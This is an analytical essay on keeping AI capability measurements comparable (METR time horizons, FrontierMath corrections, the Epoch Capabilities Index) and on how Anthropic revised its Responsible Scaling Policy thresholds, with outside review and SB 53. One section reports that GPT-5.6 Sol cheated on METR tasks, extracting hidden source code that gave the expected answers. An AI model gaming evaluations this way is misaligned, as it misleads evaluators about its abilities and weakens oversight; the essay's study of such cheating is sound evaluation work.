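If GPT-5's result comes from the original suite and Claude Opus 4.5's from the new one, the time horizon appears to have grown by a factor of 2.3 between the two models. The factor is 2.1 when both results come from the original suite and 1.5 when both come from the new one. Measured in doublings, the mixed comparison shows about twice as much progress as the new suite alone. Using the new suite for GPT-5 and the original for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a factor of only 1.35. METR's page of latest results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, avoids this problem by keeping the two series separate and dating every update.

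Even when results from the two suites aren't mixed, the trend depends on which suite is used. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the new one, although the two sets of models differ slightly. In the earlier invoice fraud calculation, the assistant was two doublings away from managing without a person. The longest safe review interval in that case would be almost eight months at the slower rate and about five and a half months at the faster one.

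METR's trend since 2019 seems more stable, with a doubling time of about 196 days on either suite. But METR never re-ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trend lines start from the same three old results. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the suites measure the same thing. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### Errors along a chain

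A test that changes every year needs a new link each time, and converting the oldest scores means multiplying all the links together. Statistical offices do this with prices because the goods people buy keep changing. The method can cause chain drift, where an index ends up above or below its starting point even though every price is back where it was. This can happen when a price falls during a sale and then recovers, if the index's weights changed in between.

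The spread among the five newer models in METR's table suggests a standard error of roughly 7% for their link factor. If every link had an independent error of that size, the total error after k links would be about 7% × √k, or 14% after four. If all four links were 7% too high, the total error would be 31%. Errors in the same direction are quite likely when, for instance, evaluators keep adding the kinds of task that the latest models are good at.

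To check for drift, a developer can keep one or two old models running and evaluate them on both the first and latest versions of the test. If the direct ratio between those results differs a lot from the product of the links between versions, the developer should use the direct ratio.

### Re-scoring old models

Re-scoring avoids link factors altogether because every model gets a result on the new test. The cost depends on what changed.

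If only the analysis has changed, evaluators don't need to rerun any tests. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake that had made all these curves too shallow. The mistake inflated the time horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest, so it also exaggerated progress. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its time horizon would fall from 320 minutes to 256, below the original 289. METR could recalculate every time horizon because it had kept the results of individual runs, as any developer should.

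Evaluators can correct a grading error by re-grading stored answers, but if the question itself was wrong, they have to ask models the corrected version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch AI did both in January 2026, after finding faults in two problems from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch re-graded old answers and found that five models had solved the problem. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch asked the corrected question again, but only of models that had scored over 10%. Skipping the other models saved effort at little risk, since one problem out of 48 is worth about two percentage points.

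Epoch made an earlier change, in November 2025, that could have mattered more. It gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) because they were increasingly running out, but it re-ran only some recent, high-performing models. An older model may therefore look worse than a newer one partly because it had a tenth as many tokens.

Rerunning a whole test is slow. METR says one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with results on its original suite. Some models were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software around them, and others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR ran two models on the new tasks just before their provider withdrew them. A developer can keep its own old models working, but it should do overlap runs on rivals' models before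 they are withdrawn.

Evaluators also have to choose which tools to give an old model. Testing it with its original tools shows how far AI has advanced since its release, while testing it with today's tools shows what someone could do with it now. The second result matters more for a threat model if anyone can still download the old model.

### FrontierMath's corrected answers

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In the second version, released on 12 June, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

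Correcting faulty problems in FrontierMath raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty problems had probably made most models look weaker than they were, because a model that solved a problem correctly got no credit if the answer key was wrong. The old scores are therefore still useful for deciding which of two models is better at mathematics, but not for comparing either model with a fixed threshold.

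If a third of a test's problems have no answer that the grader will accept, even a perfect model will score only 67%. A rule to review the test once a model scores 90% would never take effect, and people might mistake the plateau for a limit of AI. Epoch once estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, and some of that apparent limit may have come from the faulty problems. A good safeguard is to recheck any problem where several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer.

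The correction could change a single model's score substantially. The hardest tier had 48 private problems in the old version and has 41 in the new one. Suppose a model had solved 10 of the 48, or 21%. If it still solved those 10 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, its score would rise to 22 of 41, or 54%, with no change in the model. A larger rise would point to another difference between the runs, such as a bigger token budget.

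Evaluators can also build a frozen core from the problems that Epoch left unchanged. Details in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* imply that there are 203 of these. With old models' answers to these problems stored, evaluators could compare old and new models without running the old ones again. But only 31 of the problems are in the hardest tier, so the standard error there would be nine percentage points at a 50% score.

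### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which served earlier as an example of a review trigger, can compare models that have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

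A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The test's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35 more.

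Rearranging the equation gives a model's capability from its score p on one test:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI, which puts its capability at about 150. If it scores 50% on a new test, that test's difficulty is also about 150. A later model that has taken only the new test and scored 80% has a capability of about 157, assuming a slope of 0.2. The two models can be placed on the same scale because the first took both tests. In practice, the software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

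This takes little extra work because it mostly uses existing results, but it needs enough overlap. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, Anthropic has an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Too few results connect it with Epoch's data to compare the two sets of scores directly.

Scores near the top or bottom of a test are also poor measures of capability. With a slope of 0.2, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 points to the estimate, while going from 98% to 99% adds 3.5. One badly graded question could therefore change the estimate a lot. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests because few models did well on them.

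The equation depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new results make GPT-5 look stronger, it stays at 150 and other models' scores shift instead, so a model's score can change without a new test. Epoch has published scores of both 167 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the lower one in *AI in math*. The difference may only be rounding, but a developer should save a dated copy of the whole table so that it can compare scores from the same edition.

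When evaluators correct a test, they should enter the new version on the scale as a separate test. If they entered scores from FrontierMath's old and new versions under one name, the software would count easier grading as greater capability.

A single scale also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. They say their tests are probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning.

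The index is also an unreliable signal of faster progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was steady, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A developer that sees an apparent acceleration should check it against other evidence before changing its review interval.

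### When the scoring rule outweighs progress

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counts an attempt to cheat | Time horizon | 95% range |
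|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals a year and a half of progress. Under the usual rule, Sol appears slightly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier, but it appears more than 20 times as capable if cheating counts as success.

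METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other test results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The suite is also a limited test at this level, since The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

Scoring cheating by the same rule every time helps, but it doesn't make models fully comparable if some cheat more than others. A model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly will score below its ability. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. And if evaluators get better at detecting cheating, scores will fall even if the models haven't changed.

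The right rule for scoring attempts to cheat also depends on the threat model. If the concern is that AI could automate research, an attempt to cheat should count as a failure, because the model hasn't done the work. For a threat model about cyberattacks, finding hidden source code may be evidence of a dangerous skill, so evaluators should report it separately. They should choose the main rule before testing and also publish the results under the alternatives. If the choice of rule changes the conclusion, the entry in the assumptions log should be "unknown".

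### When to start a new series

When a test's only problem is that models have outgrown it, linking it to a harder one makes sense because both measure much the same thing. But the developer should usually give up on comparability if the old test measured the wrong thing. For example, a link factor between FrontierMath's two versions would not show which of a model's correct answers the old grader had rejected.

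The same applies when the threat changes. Suppose most firms start using software that pays invoices without a clerk, and the developer replaces its simulated clerks with simulated payment software. It could still run the same assistant on both tests and calculate a ratio, but the ratio would be meaningless because persuading a person and getting past a program are different skills. Similarly, a developer that needs to know whether novices succeed in the laboratory shouldn't keep relying on written biology tests just because it has years of scores from them.

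METR removed or changed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. This slightly changed what its task suite measures, making new results a little less comparable with earlier ones, but METR judged the improvement worth it.

A developer that starts a new series needs at least two results before it can estimate a trend, and more before it can trust one. Until it has a trend it can trust, it should set its review interval by the fastest rate of progress that still seems plausible. It should also announce the switch to a new series before testing the next model. Otherwise, it could drop a test just after getting a worrying result, and nobody could tell whether it did so because of a problem with the test or because of the result.

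When a test changes, the developer should leave a visible gap on the chart between the old test's results and the new test's, labelled with the date and the reason for the change. The chart should show results for at least one model on both tests, so that readers can see how much the score moved when only the test changed.

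## Who may change a threat model, and how outsiders can check the change

Developers usually keep the same threshold when they change a test. But if they change the threshold instead, they can reclassify a model from dangerous to acceptable with the same score.

In the invoice-fraud log, the developer assumes that a person must steer the assistant. Finishing at least three of 50 exchanges unaided would overturn that assumption, and in October the assistant finished four. Suppose the evaluation lead now proposes raising the threshold to ten, because an assistant that fails nine times in ten saves a fraudster hardly any work. She may well be right, but this correction would also relax the threshold, so the developer would no longer have to act on October's result. An outsider who sees only the new threshold can't tell whether she would have proposed it if the assistant had finished none. To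 judge the change, they need the old threshold, her reason, the results she had already seen and the name of whoever approved it.

### Five versions in 134 days

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. All four revisions came between the February and August Risk Reports.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
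|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April | New definition of automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and new rules for off-cycle updates |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Another definition of automated AI research, coverage dates, and a smaller group of staff who must see the unredacted Risk Report |

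The Trust is a body of outsiders that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, so version 3.2 strengthened oversight.

The February rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises to do when a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards. Under the first version, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It now promises delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. A reader who compares only the thresholds would miss this change, which may matter more than any rewording of them.

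### From "help" to "substitute"

The May revision reworded the novel-weapons threshold, and the July version kept the new text. The wordings of Anthropic in February and Anthropic in July differ in four ways:

| | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must be able to do | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier, from design to deployment |
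| Who uses it | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |
| Point of comparison | None given | What the team could do with, for example, the best AI models of 2023 |

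The move from "help" to "substitute" is probably the largest of the changes. It makes the threshold harder to reach, since an AI could save a team months of work without replacing a world-leading specialist. But the change to the level of harm makes the threshold easier to reach, and the fixed comparison with 2023 is stricter than a moving baseline, so the rewording is not purely a relaxation.

The August 2026 Risk Report, according to Constantin, concluded that Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. In February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give uplift to actors who were already well resourced. Its assessment of uplift therefore rose, but its models stayed below the threshold. The February threshold covered models that could "significantly" help threat actors, so if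 Anthropic had kept that wording, it would have had to explain why the August finding did not meet it.

### Successive definitions of automated research

The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more often. In 2025, Anthropic had two levels, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, the rewrite replaced that threshold.

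The new threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer either to overall progress or to the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose overall progress and gave two ways to meet the threshold:

- AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
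- Progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

In July, Anthropic added a requirement to the second route that progress also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to it. The route now also requires that further acceleration seem "likely", while in April it required only that acceleration "could" follow.

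Readers can sometimes tell from the logic of such a change whether it makes a threshold easier or harder to meet. Adding an alternative way to meet it can only make it easier, and adding a condition can only make it harder. The July change added a condition to the second route, so it made that route harder to meet. The change from February to April could have made the threshold easier or harder to meet, because Anthropic also replaced the rate it was comparing with.

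Suppose an index of AI progress rose by 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 12 points a year in the fastest sustained period without much help from AI. This year it would have risen by 7 points without AI, but it actually rises by 16, and the other conditions hold:

| Definition | Yearly rise needed | Met by a rise of 16? |
|---|---|---|
| February | 2 × 8 = 16 | Yes |
| April | 2 × 7 = 14 | Yes |
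| July | The higher of 2 × 7 and 2 × 12 = 24 | No |

If the index would have risen by 10 points without AI instead of 7, the April definition would require a rise of 20 and the answer would be no. Nobody can observe what the rise would have been without AI, so an outsider would have to trust Anthropic's estimate. The July condition is harder to meet but easier to check, because it uses measured progress. The change from April to July shows that a revision can be both a correction and a relaxation.

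Anthropic has given a firmer marker for the first route. By thezvi's account, Anthropic thinks a model able to replace all its researchers would score 85% on CoBench, the test on which Model 2 scored 62.8%. If a later model scores 86% and Anthropic then raises the marker to 95%, everyone will be able to see the change.

### The case for changing the wording

When Anthropic announced the February rewrite, it said that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but staff could not establish whether they had passed them. In biology, the models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and laboratory trials are too slow to settle the question. Anthropic says it put the relevant safeguards in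 place anyway.

It gave brief reasons for the later changes. The new weapons threshold was meant "to better track the threat model of concern", and the threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Its case is probably strongest for the weapons threshold, because "significantly help" has no clear cutoff. AI speeds up most desk work, so any good general model will eventually significantly help a team of scientists, whether or not their work is harmful. If a company announced a crossed threshold because of ordinary time savings, fewer people might listen the next time. Even thezvi, who criticises the rewording, isn't much worried by a measured uplift of 1.42 times. He worries about extreme acceleration, and most of all about AI that lets people do things they couldn't do at all before, which is close to what "functionally substitute" describes.

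### The case against changing it near the line

thezvi's main objection is to the timing. Developers make commitments of the form "if X happens, we will do Y" in advance because they expect to find excuses once they are in a hurry to release something. If they can change X as a model approaches it, the commitment gives way just when it should bind them. He wants developers to honour a threshold even when they think that a particular case shouldn't count, and to accept some real costs for doing so.

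He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen rules, because they would avoid writing strict ones if they could never relax them. But he thinks they should need much better evidence to do so than they do now, especially when a pending event prompts the change. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects companies to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects them to act on an obviously dangerous model that hasn't crossed the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

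He adds that replacing scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario for the weapons threshold, but that it is risky to consider only that scenario. A team might be stuck on one problem and need help only with that.

The dates give his concern some support. The new weapons threshold took effect on 26 May. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, according to MCNAIR, which has published an outside review of Anthropic's weapons assessments. Staff probably had at least some of that model's test results when they proposed the change. This doesn't show that the results prompted the change, but no one can rule that out from the change log.

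Anthropic treats the threshold mainly as a measurement to correct when it gives the wrong answer, while thezvi treats it as a promise the company should keep even when it is inconvenient. A developer could respect both views by applying a stricter threshold immediately but a relaxed one only to models whose testing begins after it publishes the change. Under that rule, Anthropic would have judged Opus 4.8 by the February wording. Even if the model had crossed that threshold, the planned response was to extend existing protections to more uses and make recommendations to policymakers. The added burden might have been modest, since by thezvi's account Anthropic later put very strict biology filters on Mythos 5 without declaring the threshold crossed.

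### Change logs and board approval

Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and to recording the differences. For versions 3.1 to 3.3, it also published redlines, which are copies with the changes marked. Anyone can use these to see which words changed, but not why.

The May log entry covers the weapons threshold in a single clause, with no example of a model or situation that the new wording would treat differently. The July entry on automated research is much better because it settles the disputed case of steady progress that would have been much slower without AI. Every entry for a changed threshold should include at least one example like this.

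Readers also can't rely on a developer's description of a change as minor. On its website, Anthropic called the April changes minor and said they did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's change log, it likewise described them as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that the new definition of automated research involved "some substantive changes".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. This gives people outside the testing teams a chance to object. But the same officer also approves decisions to deploy models and interprets the policy. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to Risk Reports, which the board normally receives afterwards. The board must explicitly approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument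 that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

Changing the wording of a threshold therefore requires the board's approval, but interpreting the existing wording more loosely usually doesn't. If the board refuses to loosen a threshold, people might reinterpret it instead, which leaves no marked edit in the document. The board should therefore also see any decision that depends on a disputed interpretation. In the fraud example, nobody whose product launch depends on the change from three exchanges to ten should approve it.

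### What METR found with inside access

Outside reviewers can check evidence that isn't in any log. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the questions from an internal survey of 16 staff, some details of its follow-up and other unpublished evidence. Most of Anthropic's own tests were saturated, so it had relied mainly on this survey to conclude that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low.

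The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

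Five of the 16 participants initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. According to METR, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could make the results understate the risk, even if everyone was honest.

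METR also disputed the reasoning that connected the survey to the risk. It argued that AI could speed up research dramatically by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction, and that Anthropic gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field. It published one review of the report as it stood and another that took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix listing the differences. Readers can therefore see what the review led Anthropic to fix.

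The process had limits. It took from 6 March to 8 May, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic let METR publish without redactions, but METR wants future agreements to limit that right to redacting sensitive material. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its work can't settle the dispute over that threshold.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version is significantly redacted. Making this threshold harder to reach can therefore postpone compulsory outside review. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an earlier review, but Constantin and thezvi both report that it did not request one for the August report. A better rule would make a threshold change itself a reason for outside review.

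### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 gives outsiders some legal backing. If a large developer makes a material change to its published framework for managing catastrophic risk, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

However, Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements such as SB 53's. Rewording a threshold in the policy might not trigger the duty unless the company also changes the compliance framework. Anyone checking a change should therefore compare both documents. And a developer could justify a change by explaining why the new wording is better, without saying whether any of its models would have crossed the old threshold.

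### Reporting one cycle under both definitions

A simple way to supply that information is to assess models under both the old and new definitions for one review cycle, using the same evidence. This resembles an overlap run, except that the developer changes the definition and keeps the test results. The old definition should be the one in force at the last full report, so that the comparison shows the combined effect of any smaller changes made since. For Anthropic's August report, that would have meant assessing models under both version 3.0 and version 3.4.

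For the novel-weapons threshold, the public evidence fills in only part of the comparison:

| Risk Report | February wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Not crossed | Probably not crossed, since a model that gives no uplift could hardly replace a specialist |
| August 2026 | Unknown | Not crossed |

The unknown result doesn't mean the models crossed the old threshold. Their uplift may apply to weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 but not to anything "far beyond" it, which would fall short of the February wording. The "relevant threat actors" may also be better resourced than the teams Anthropic had in mind in February. The size of the uplift is unclear from the public account, as is whether Anthropic measured it against older AI, current rivals or no AI.

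Anthropic could probably resolve most of this in a paragraph, without publishing anything useful to an attacker. It may already have the evidence, since MCNAIR says its assessment covers whether models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. The company should also state which models' results its staff had seen when they proposed the new wording.

If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer should say so prominently and keep the safeguards that the old threshold required until an outside reviewer has examined the change. If the old wording is too vague to apply, the developer should show this by giving two reasonable readings that lead to different answers. That would support Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity better than a line in a change log.

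It would also help to publish an estimate that doesn't depend on where the threshold is. According to thezvi, the August report puts the chance that a given threat actor attempts to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses it at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. The overall figures he cites, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times as high, which would fit about ten actors.

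A more capable model can change such an estimate, but rewording a threshold can't. If AI doubled the chance of success, the upper figure would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 25. thezvi objects that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. To show outsiders how much risk its models add, Anthropic would therefore need to give the estimate both with and without them.
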